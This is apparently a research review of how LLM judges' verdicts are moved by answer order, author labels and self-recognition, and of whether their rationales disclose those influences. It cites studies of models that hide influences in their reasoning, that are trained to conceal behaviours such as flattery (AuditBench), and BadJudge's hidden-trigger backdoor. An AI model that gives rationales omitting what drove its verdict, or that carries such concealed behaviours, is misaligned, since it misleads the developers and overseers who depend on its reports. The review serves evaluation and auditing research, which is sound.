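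The contrastive vectors changed nearly all the unjustified verdicts, but also nearly all the justified ones. A vector that encoded only "choose the other model's summary" would give the same pattern, because it would reverse the verdict whenever Llama had chosen its own summary, justifiably or not, and would change few verdicts where Llama had already chosen GPT-3.5's. Barzdukas and colleagues do not draw this inference from the flip rates. They suggest instead that self-preference may involve several directions, or a nonlinear representation.

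The way the vector was built makes the simpler reading plausible. Every biased choice in the contrast is a choice of Llama's own summary. If most of the unbiased choices were for GPT-3.5's summary, the subtraction would capture which summary the judge chose along with any cause of bias.

When the prompt hides who wrote each summary, a vector's effect must depend on some other difference between the summaries, such as style or position. All three example prompts printed in the paper list Llama's summary first. If the steering tests generally did so, a push towards answering "2" would be enough to produce the pattern without any authorship signal. Three examples are too few to establish this, but Barzdukas and colleagues name order bias as a major confound for the contrastive method.

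With authors hidden, the optimised vector is more selective, changing 97% of the unjustified verdicts and about half of those in each other group. But its training targeted unjustified cases, and changing half of the correct verdicts leaves the judge no better than chance on them. DPO corrected fewer unjustified verdicts but changed far fewer correct ones.

The figures for the written warning are hard to believe. Taken literally, they mean the warning reversed every justified self-preference and no unjustified ones. They would make more sense as the share of correct verdicts that stayed the same, but the paper defines every entry as a share that changed. This casts some doubt on the rest of the table.

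Barzdukas and colleagues also show that steering brought Llama's average probability of choosing itself close to the outside judges' average. This is a weak test because the averages can match regardless of which choices steering reverses. If a judge chooses itself in 80 of 100 comparisons and the reference rate is 50%, reversing any 30 of those 80 choices will match the reference rate, even if all 30 were correct.

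The reference labels are least reliable for the supposedly unjustified verdicts, which are the ones that matter most. Human checkers agreed with the outside judges on 80.2% of 283 decisions overall, but on only 43.8% of these verdicts. Llama and the outside judges had chosen different summaries in these cases, so the checkers sided with Llama more often than not. A vector that reverses 97% of these verdicts may introduce as many mistakes as it removes. The later comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Breaking the Mirror*, suggests that many such verdicts may come from uncertainty in any case.

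### When nobody names the author

The most direct recent test of self-recognition in judging used fine-tuning rather than activation analysis. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers in AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. After training on the pairwise format, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 ranks and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of the seven training conditions.

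They also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, which moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 ranks. Training Qwen to claim text from the larger GPT-OSS 120B moved that model's answers up by 0.33 ranks. This resembles the third test in the table, and the result is what we would expect if recognition drove the preference. Getting better at noticing style would not explain why the judges' preference followed the false claim of authorship.

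However, the training may have only taught the model to pick Qwen's text in one kind of comparison, and it may keep doing so in another without treating the text as its own. The effects were largest for the training formats most similar to judging, which fits that explanation. Researchers could test it by training GPT-OSS on the same examples to answer "Which text did Qwen write?" If Qwen's answers rose just as far in the rankings, the model's claim of authorship would not be needed to explain the effect.

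Even without that problem, the experiment only shows what a judge does after recognition training. None of the studies here shows that a judge without this training uses recognition of its own text when it compares unlabelled answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram's interventions cover position, length, language and quality, but not authorship. Chen, Wang and colleagues also examined self-preference through attention, but attention weights show only which tokens a head takes information from, not whether that information changed the verdict.

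Ackerman and Panickssery's method could supply the missing test of whether a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them. During a quality comparison, researchers could remove the recognition direction from the judge's activations as it reads its own unlabelled answer, then do the same as it reads another model's equally weak answer. If this reduced only the judge's excess preference for its own answer, and removing a direction for friendly, assistant-like style did not reduce that preference, that would be good evidence that the judge had used recognition.

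## What the rationale names and what moved the verdict

A judge may prefer an answer because of its position, label or familiar style, but someone who reads only the rationale won't know this unless the rationale mentions it. To measure how often rationales mention such influences, researchers compare the factors that changed a set of verdicts with the factors the rationales name.

### Coding rationales against causes

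Researchers first establish what moved each verdict, usually with a swap test. They then mark the factors each rationale names and cross-tabulate the two sets of results.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and writes a rationale for each verdict. When researchers reverse the order of the answers, the judge picks the other answer in 30 pairs, so order decided those 30 verdicts. The rationale mentions order for one of those 30 pairs and for none of the other 70.

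| | Rationale mentions order | Rationale does not mention order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order decided the verdict | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Order did not decide the verdict | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The judge disclosed the influence of order in 1 of the 30 verdicts that depended on it, or about 3%. In the other 70 cases, the judge was right not to mention order. Counting those 70 and the one disclosure as correct gives a score of 71%, which mostly reflects how often order made no difference.

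Overall rates can't replace the table. If order decided 30 verdicts and 30 rationales mentioned it, those could be the same 30 cases or 60 different ones.

If answer order "decided" a verdict, that means only that the judge would have chosen differently had the answers been swapped. In a close comparison, the content of the answers may have been just as necessary to the verdict. A rationale that praises the first answer's accuracy could then name a real cause but omit the effect of order.

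It is hard to code whether a rationale discloses what moved the verdict. A judge that writes "regardless of order, A is better" mentions order without admitting that it had any effect. "More detailed" might describe an answer's content, or it might be a flattering term for its length. A yes-or-no code also hides differences among the rationales that don't disclose the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into a model's private thinking and then asked the model why its answer left something out. It sorted the replies into three categories that would also suit judges: disclosing the inserted reasoning, making up another reason, and evading the question.

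Many researchers use a language model to label what a rationale mentions, which adds errors. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used one to decide whether written reasoning mentioned a hint they had planted in the prompt. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same sample, a model that never reported a mention would have agreed with their labels slightly more often, about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their main tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

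### Labels that judges follow without mentioning

Besides the author labels described earlier, *The Silent Judge* tested labels that dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a Reddit dataset, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950. This 30-point gap fell to 16 points on the stories. Gemini's gap was 16 points on the factual questions and 4 points on the stories.

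The study collected 34 sets of 100 rationales across all the author and date labels. The judges wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and no rationale cited a label as a reason.

A rationale can leave out a factor that moved the verdict even when the judge was right to consider that factor. For example, a judge can have good reason to mark down a factual answer labelled 1950, since it may well be out of date, but a rationale that mentions only the answer's clarity is still incomplete.

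*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Its main measure is how many percentage points the first answer's win rate changes when the labels swap places. This is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The table gives the results for date labels from five of the judges.

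| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift, stories | Rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. The GPT-4o figures are the same as those in *The Silent Judge*, which three of the same researchers wrote, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about that model.

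Marioriyad and colleagues count mentions over all rationales, not just those for verdicts that the label changed. Even so, the overall mention rate and the verdict shift are sometimes enough to show that most rationales for those verdicts omit the label. With education labels on the stories, Qwen3's verdicts shifted by 74 points, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. Each of the 100 pairs has two rationales, one for each way of assigning the labels, so about 26 of the 200 mention education. The verdicts followed the label in at least 74 pairs, which have 148 rationales. Even if all 26 mentions are in these pairs, 122 of the 148 rationales, or 82%, do not mention the label that changed the verdict.

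For date labels on factual answers, the same judge's overall rates show very little about whether its rationales mention the date when its verdicts follow it. About 114 of the 200 rationales mention the date, and the verdicts followed it in at least 32 pairs. If they did so in exactly 32, anywhere from none to all of those pairs' 64 rationales could mention the date.

The ethnicity results show why a rationale's mention of a label is weak evidence that the label affected the verdict. On factual answers, 46% of Qwen3's rationales and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the author's ethnicity, yet their verdicts shifted by −3 and 0 points, respectively. The judges may have mentioned the label only to dismiss it, or changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Cross-tabulating individual verdicts would distinguish these possibilities.

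On average across the labels, judges mentioned the label in 10% of rationales for factual answers and 2% for stories, although the labels shifted verdicts more for stories (23 points versus 18). Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on hidden shortcuts when quality is subjective. It may also be easier to cite a date or a qualification as a legitimate reason when the question is factual.

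### Rationales that change when the verdict does not

*Faithful or Fabricated?* instead tests whether labels alter the rationale when the verdict stays the same. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In each pair, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The judges saw the pairs without labels, then with one summary labelled as written by a language model and the other by a traditional algorithm, and then with the labels swapped.

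Without labels, each judge picked summary 1 between 46% and 55% of the time. With labels, each picked it between 75% and 100% of the time, and swapping the labels didn't change that range. The labels affected the verdicts, but the judges didn't favour either label. Perhaps any label made these judges favour the first summary listed. It is hard to specify what a faithful rationale should have mentioned without knowing what moved the verdicts.

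To compare rationales, the paper converts each one into a vector and computes

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2},$$

which is 0 when the vectors $x$ and $y$ point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. For verdicts that stayed the same, the paper reports an average of 0.75 to 0.81. Taken literally, this means a cosine between −0.50 and −0.62, which is implausible for two short texts about the same pair of summaries. In another of the paper's tests, which padded one summary with redundant words, the same measure gave 0.14 to 0.18. The larger figures may measure something else, such as the share of rationales that changed by more than some threshold.

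A second measure scores a rationale 1 if its vector is closer to a description of the label it is supposed to favour and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. The score averaged about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and at most 0.10 for three of the judges. The paper treats these low values as weak alignment with the label. But rationales that favour neither label should average about 0.5, so values near zero would mean that the rationales strongly favoured the other label or that the descriptions were a poor basis for comparison. The study suggests that labels can change a rationale without changing the verdict, but its figures don't show how much the rationale changes.

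The main limitation of all three papers is that their standard prompts ask for the choice before the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the choice. The experiments therefore test only whether judges report a cause afterwards, and leave the more common format, in which the judge reasons first, untested. None of the three papers counts how often rationales mention answer order.

The evidence on reasoning written before a verdict comes mostly from question answering. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased prompts towards a particular answer and found that models argued for that answer without mentioning the bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported similar behaviour in models trained to reason at length. Zaman and Srivastava also found it with three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares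 marking an option. They looked only at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In three small models, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of these cases for every hint and question set. In two larger models, including the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the lowest rate was 65%.

### Is the verdict settled before the rationale?

Even when a judge writes its rationale first, the verdict may already be determined, and the rationale may only justify it. Researchers could check for this by training a probe to predict the verdict from the judge's activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes the rationale. No study described here has done this with a judge, since Shaik and colleagues saved activations only after the reasoning.

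Suppose such a probe predicted 90 of 100 verdicts correctly. The rationale could still have affected the verdicts. It may have changed the outcome in some of the 10 cases the probe got wrong. In the other 90, the judge may have leaned towards A, written reasons for A, and then followed those reasons, so that the early leaning affected the verdict only through the rationale. If researchers swapped in reasons for B, the verdict might change even though the probe had predicted the original verdict correctly.

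A probe might also succeed because one answer was clearly better. The judge's activations would reflect that early, and careful reasoning would reach the same conclusion. A failed probe would be ambiguous too, since the early leaning might exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges wrote out their reasoning and then chose among four verdicts, one of which was "conflicting". The researchers had hoped to tell from the token probabilities at the verdict whether a judge had come close to choosing "conflicting". They concluded that this was impossible, because the written reasoning had already settled the decision and the verdict token only copied it. If so, intervening just before such a judge's verdict may show how the model copies a decision but little about how it reached one.

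Researchers can test the rationale more directly by cutting it short or replacing it. If they cut it after each sentence and force a verdict, they can see when the verdict stops changing. If the verdict is the same without any rationale, the judge didn't need one in that case, though it may still have used the one it wrote. If researchers substitute a rationale for the other answer and the verdict changes to match, the judge is responding to the rationale. This wouldn't show that the original rationale gave the judge's true reasons, because a judge could respond just as strongly to reasons it had invented.

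Zaman and Srivastava ran a test of this kind on question answering. They took cases in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint. The hinted answer depended on the reasoning in the cases where it changed, but in most of the others the model still gave it without any reasoning.

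Studies of judges give only indirect evidence about whether writing a rationale changes the verdict. Lai and colleagues found that scores from Llama-3.1-8B agreed better with human scores when the judge wrote its reasons first, so writing the reasons first must have changed some scores. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a prompt that made judges quote evidence for each criterion before scoring raised the number of ties from none to between 824 and 937 per 1,000 unlabelled pairs. Those ties were probably right, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But the prompt's instructions also differed in other ways from those of the prompt it was compared with, and those differences may have changed the verdicts instead.

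### Separating the two routes

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a factor's effect on the verdict passes through the written rationale. To apply it to answer order, researchers would have a judge write one rationale for each order, then collect a verdict for each pairing of order and rationale. When they paired a rationale with the other order, they would have to rename the assistants in it so that "Assistant A" still referred to the right answer.

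The table gives invented probabilities that a judge prefers the detailed one of two lists.

| Order in the prompt | Rationale written with the detailed list first | Rationale written with the detailed list second |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed list first | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Detailed list second | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Moving the detailed list from second to first raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.80, a total effect of 0.45. Changing only the prompt raises it from 0.35 to 0.45, a direct effect of 0.10. Changing only the rationale raises it from 0.35 to 0.70, an indirect effect of 0.35. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they need not in general. In this example, order affects the probability mostly by changing what the judge writes, even if neither rationale mentions order.

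Zaman and Srivastava made the same calculation for hints, using only reasoning that did not mention them. Let $x$ be the plain prompt, $x_h$ the prompt with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning written after each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

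With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. For Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

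An indirect effect doesn't prove that the reasoning steps influenced the answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the model may copy that conclusion, which makes B more probable even if the earlier steps only justified a decision already made. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove any sentence that states or implies the final answer. With judges, that includes any sentence that names a winner.

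Replacing text also misses information that the words don't express. The judge's activations at each token of the rationale can carry information about the answers and their order. Researchers could test this by running the judge on both orders, with the same rationale after each, and patching the activations over the rationale's tokens from one run into the other. If the verdict changed, the rationale's activations would be carrying information about order that affects the verdict, even though the words were identical. None of the judge studies described here includes this experiment.

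### Does silence make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many components, so any short account of it in words must leave things out. Reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without misdescribing the rest of the process. They do not claim that all such reasoning is faithful.

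Part of their evidence is that other tests, including the replacement test above, give different results from the hint test. Another of these tests trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counts the reasoning as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer. At least half the eligible cases from Llama-3.2-3B passed that test, although none of the reasoning had mentioned the hint. This supports the claim that the reasoning was connected to the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning accurately explains why the model chose that answer.

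Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each prompt and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. For the metadata and black-squares hints, increasing $k$ made little difference. They infer that many of the failures to mention the professor come from limited space and selective reporting, since the hint does get mentioned when more responses are sampled.

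However, this measure can be high even when most responses don't mention the hint. If each response has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 0.81. The chance of at least one success can never fall as attempts are added, so the rise with $k$ is not evidence for incompleteness over occasional honesty, contrary to what the paper suggests. The flat curves for the other hints could mean that the models almost never mention those hints. People who use a judge usually read one rationale, so the rate for a single attempt is more relevant to them.

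The mediation results are the strongest part of the case because they suggest that reasoning can help produce an answer while omitting the hint that shaped it. A text can likewise transmit a bias without describing it. In the invented example with the two lists, most of the effect of order passes through the rationale, yet someone reading the rationale would not learn that order mattered.

The omission matters more for some uses of the rationale than for others. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning written by language models, counts a chain of reasoning as unfaithful if it leaves out an essential step, even if all the steps included are valid. By that standard, a rationale that omits a deciding factor in the verdict would probably be unfaithful.

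Arunkumar (2026) shows in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* how a true but incomplete explanation can mislead someone who acts on it. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too much in assets and already owns a home, either of which disqualifies them. A model explains the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it is refused because of the home. Arunkumar collected explanations from 20 models across seven sets of rules. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a refusal with several, 37% mentioned nothing the applicant could change to be accepted.

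Those models were explaining the decisions of rule systems, not their own verdicts, but the problem applies to judges too. If a developer's answer loses because it came second and was slightly less detailed, a rationale that mentions only detail gives a real cause but leaves out order. The developer might then add detail to the wrong answers, or train a model on the verdict as if it reflected only quality. For this use, the omission is a serious failure even if everything in the rationale is true.

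A judge's rationales can also contradict each other, which incompleteness doesn't explain. In the etiquette example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed. At most one of those descriptions can be right, so at least one rationale was wrong as well as incomplete. Coders can look for such reversals by comparing the two rationales from a swap test, without deciding whether a faithful rationale must mention order.

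### Rationales and internal causes together

No study appears to have coded a judge's rationales and measured the internal causes of its verdicts on the same comparisons. Many studies of judges' internals could not have done so, because their judges wrote no rationale. Xu and colleagues steered judges that printed only a number. Mukherjee and Sitaram treat a judge as going straight from the question and answers to a probability for each verdict, and they intervene where it forms that verdict. Maiya and colleagues gave the judge a sentence stating a choice.

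Shaik and colleagues come closest, because their judges wrote brief reasoning and the researchers kept each response. Coding the responses for the 199 JudgeBench pairs on which Qwen3-8B flipped its verdict would show how often this judge mentions order when order determines the verdict, and whether it praises opposite answers for the same quality.

To test for an internal cause as well, researchers could find the attention heads responsible for position bias in this judge, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did in theirs, and remove them in the same runs. They would need to remove the heads once while the judge writes its rationale and once only at the verdict, with the original rationale left in place. If the preference changed only when the heads were removed during the writing, the order of the answers probably affected the verdict through the rationale. If removing them at the verdict was enough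 to change the preference, order affected the verdict by a more direct route than the rationale.

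## Whether internal analysis checks faithfulness better than swap tests

Removing attention heads while a judge writes its rationale takes far more work than reversing the order of two answers, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the question. The table compares swap tests with internal analysis (probes, patching, ablation and steering) on five tasks that come up when checking a rationale.

| Task | Swap test | Internal analysis | Better choice today |
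|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a factor moved a given verdict | Yes, if researchers can exchange the factor | Yes, with good controls | Swap test |
| Finding factors nobody listed | No | Little evidence on judges | Other behavioural methods |
| Flagging doubtful verdicts without a second run | No | Partly | Internal analysis |
| Showing that a rationale omits the real factor | Yes, alongside a reading of the rationale | Can add how the factor acted | Swap test |
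| Working on closed models | Yes | Only for the developer | Swap test |

### Did this factor move this verdict?

Swap tests can show that order affected a particular verdict without any theory of how the model works internally. They also use only prompts that could occur in normal use, whereas steering can push the model into a state that no real prompt produces. Negative results are clearer too. If reversing the answers leaves the verdict unchanged, their order did not decide it, but if removing a direction has no effect, the same information may still be present in other directions, as Maiya and colleagues pointed out about their own test.

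The best argument for internal analysis is that a swap test combines several influences that can cancel. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 logits to whichever answer is labeled "Assistant A" and 0.5 to whichever comes second. In the usual layout, where Assistant A's answer comes first, each answer gets one bonus in either order, so the verdict never flips and the swap test finds no bias. Renaming the assistants would expose these two influences. But researchers need access to the model to separate the effect of distance from that of the causal mask, which they could do by changing the position numbers without changing the mask.

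Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, give an example of what a behavioural test can miss. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates and confidence were the same for both groups, but the activations differed, and the gap grew through most of the layers. Adding the average difference to the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction and few in the other. They also found that another language model could reword the prompt until Gemma discriminated against the Black-associated names.

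That is a strong case for using internal analysis to study how the model might behave under a different prompt, but a weaker one for using it to check faithfulness. Unless individual changes cancelled out, the names did not affect the original decisions, so an explanation that left them out omitted nothing that mattered. Similarly, the toy judge described earlier contained a number that could reverse any verdict but played no part in its real ones. The steering was also extreme, adding five to forty times the average difference between paired applications at its non-zero settings.

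### Finding factors nobody listed

A swap test can't reveal a factor that nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose what to swap. One of the fullest searches for such factors in judges doesn't use the judges' activations, although they seem a natural place to search because they contain whatever the judge computed.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) uses 27,734 pairs of responses from three datasets of human preferences, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the better response in each pair. All three are closed models, so the researchers worked from the text of the responses. They used a separate OpenAI model to convert each response into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one response's vector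 from the other's.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns to rebuild its input from a list of 32 features, using only about four at a time. The restriction encourages each feature to capture one recognisable contrast, such as answering a request versus refusing it. GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs in which it was strongest. GPT-5-mini then read 100 other pairs and picked the response that better fitted the description. For 18 of the 32 features, its picks matched the feature more often than chance. Principal component analysis, a simpler method, produced only four features that met this standard.

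Few people would have thought to test some of these contrasts. With length held constant, all three judges favoured responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes over responses that embraced uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. People were also at least seven percentage points more favourable than the judges to responses that framed a situation as personal growth instead of focusing on emotions and empathy.

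The features can also suggest explanations for known biases. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where people disagreed with that choice, the feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference about how responses handle harmful requests.

Wedgwood and colleagues also applied the method to advice from Reddit. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 was about 16 points more favourable than Reddit users to responses that explained formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance equipment. However, the judge agreed with users on only about 30% of the Reddit pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing the labels would raise agreement to about 70%, the rate on the main data, so someone should check the labels before relying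 on the Reddit results.

The 32 features predicted verdicts on the main data only moderately, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66. Networks trained on the verdicts themselves reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the features drawn from them had a reliable description. The method also can't find position bias, because the embeddings contain no information about which response came first. The researchers found by counting choices that Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response 61.2% of the time.

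These features are also only correlated with the verdicts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a causal test for a reward model, which scores answers for use in training. It generated possible reasons for the model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, kept those that survived counterfactual tests, and merged similar ones, leaving six. This is close to a swap test on factors that nobody had listed in advance.

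Other behavioural methods are limited to a preset list of attributes or do not test a particular model. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits verdicts to 87 attributes. This can reveal surprises, such as Gemma-3-27B giving more weight to empathy than to correctness, but it would miss any attribute that isn't on the list. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, recovered known reward-model biases towards length and formatting without anyone specifying them in advance. It used only preference data, so it could not check whether a particular model relied on them.

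A sparse autoencoder trained on a judge's own activations might find factors that response embeddings leave out, including the order of the responses. Researchers could then remove a feature from the activations and see whether the verdict changed.

### Flagging doubtful verdicts with one run

Swap tests don't work when only one run per comparison is practical. The flip probes need only one run, and the argument for using them depends on their AUROC being 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of a baseline that needs no inner layers.

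A probe might save runs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and the judge flips on 20% of them. Judging every pair in both orders takes 20,000 runs. The developer could instead judge every pair once, reverse 500 pairs to train a probe, and then reverse only the 2,850 (30%) of the remaining 9,500 that the probe rates riskiest, for a total of 13,350 runs. If those pairs contain 70% of the remaining 1,900 flips, the developer finds 1,330 and misses 570.

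That might be acceptable for ranking models on a large benchmark, but less so if someone will act on each verdict. The probe also needs checking on any new kind of material, which Shaik and colleagues note still requires judging a sample of pairs in both orders.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a related use, withholding the verdicts a system is least sure of. On adversarial LLMBar, the judges' own verdict margins were worse than chance at identifying which verdicts to withhold (0.431), and confidence from the probe improved on them by 0.39. But their procedure uses activations from both orders, so it still requires the second run.

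### Learning from swap results

A flip probe learns from pairs that researchers have already judged in both orders. The swap test supplies both the probe's training labels and the labels used to score it. If the probe predicts a flip and the verdict stays the same, the probe is wrong by definition. A perfect score would mean perfect agreement with the swap test, so no score on this task could show that the probe is the better detector.

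The probe also reproduces the faults in its labels. In the earlier example of a judge that flipped on 30 of 100 pairs, a perfect flip probe would identify all 30 but would not distinguish flips caused by the steady pull from those caused by near-ties.

Random errors are a partial exception. If a judge samples its words, its verdict can flip by chance after a single swap. A probe trained on many pairs may average out this randomness and estimate a pair's chance of flipping better than one swap can. But researchers would have to repeat the swap many times on each pair to show that the probe's estimates were better.

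The failure predictor built by Xu and colleagues has a similar dependence, because it learned from score drops that the researchers caused by adding seven known cues. Unlike the test that produced its labels, it can assess an answer without a plain version for comparison, but it may miss drops caused by other kinds of cues.

Ablation depends less on swap results. Mukherjee and Sitaram needed both orders to measure position bias and how far ablation reduced it. But they also found that a few attention heads produced a third to a half of the bias, which swap tests alone could not have shown.

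To show that internal analysis can correct a swap test, researchers need independent evidence of what moved the verdict. Human preference labels don't provide it, because they concern which answer is better. A successful prediction could help. For example, an analysis of a judge's attention heads might imply that placing the question after the answers would remove its position bias. If nobody had tried that layout and a swap test then confirmed the prediction, the result would support a claim made without swap results for that layout. Researchers could also train a bias into a judge, so that they know about it before running any test.

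### Biases planted by training

Researchers could adapt the design of *Self-Interpretability* (2025) for judges. The paper fine-tuned models to make pairwise choices using preset weights for different attributes, estimated the weights they had learned from 5,000 choices, and asked the models to report those weights.

If a judge were trained this way, researchers could work out what decided each verdict. Suppose they train it to give 2 points per unit of accuracy and 1 point for a citation. Answer A is more accurate by 0.3 units, worth 0.6 points, and only answer B has a citation, worth 1 point. The judge picks B but would have picked A without the citation, so a rationale that praises only B's clarity leaves out the deciding factor. Training may not produce exactly the intended weights, so the researchers would also need to check which weights the judge had learned.

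*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a similar idea to test faithfulness metrics. It edits a model's knowledge, uses the edit to pair a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one, and measures how often each metric scores the faithful one higher.

*BadJudge* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant a bias in a judge by training it to give the top score to any answer that contains a hidden trigger. But no published audit seems to have compared how well internal and behavioural methods find such a bias.

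The closest comparison uses chat assistants. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

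The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all behavioural, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, for example to make the target continue raw text or write the user's next message. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and then with the weaker of two methods for discouraging confessions. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by about 4 points.

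Individual cases were less one-sided. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, while two of the behavioural tools reached 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, but a behavioural tool succeeded in at least 14 of 16 runs.

These results don't show that swap tests would beat internal analysis on judges. The winning tools worked partly by getting models to produce text that resembled their training data, which is very different from reversing the order of two answers. The agent also didn't use some of the internal evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable investigator might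 have done better with the same tool.

How researchers plant a bias also affects how well internal analysis recovers it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, four internal methods varied widely in how well they recovered the same quirk. It was often harder to recover from models that acquired it during a realistic version of their original preference training than from models fine-tuned on it afterwards. A planted-bias test for judges should therefore use several training methods, because a single method that makes biases easy to detect could make internal analysis look better than it would be on biases that arise by themselves.

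### What the rationale leaves out

Researchers can show that a rationale omits the effect of order by running a swap test and reading the rationale, without examining activations.

Behavioural methods can also test factors that are hard to swap. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted a statistical model to language models' choices about drugs, policy and software, then used it to estimate which attribute drove each choice. The language models named the same attribute 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the statistical model, particularly where two attributes mattered almost equally, so the 39% mismatch rate does not measure how often the language models' explanations were unfaithful.

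Internal analysis can do more to explain how the omitted factor acted. The mediation analysis described earlier partly explains this without using activations, but it can't detect information about order that is present in the rationale's activations but not in its words. Testing for that information requires an internal intervention such as patching.

Outside researchers can't analyse the internals of a closed judge. They could study an open model as a stand-in, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found that bias directions from one judge also shifted another judge's scores. But judges can differ in which slot they favour, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4 did in the swap tests described earlier. Identifying one judge's position heads may therefore do little to explain another's verdicts.

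### A combined check on one comparison

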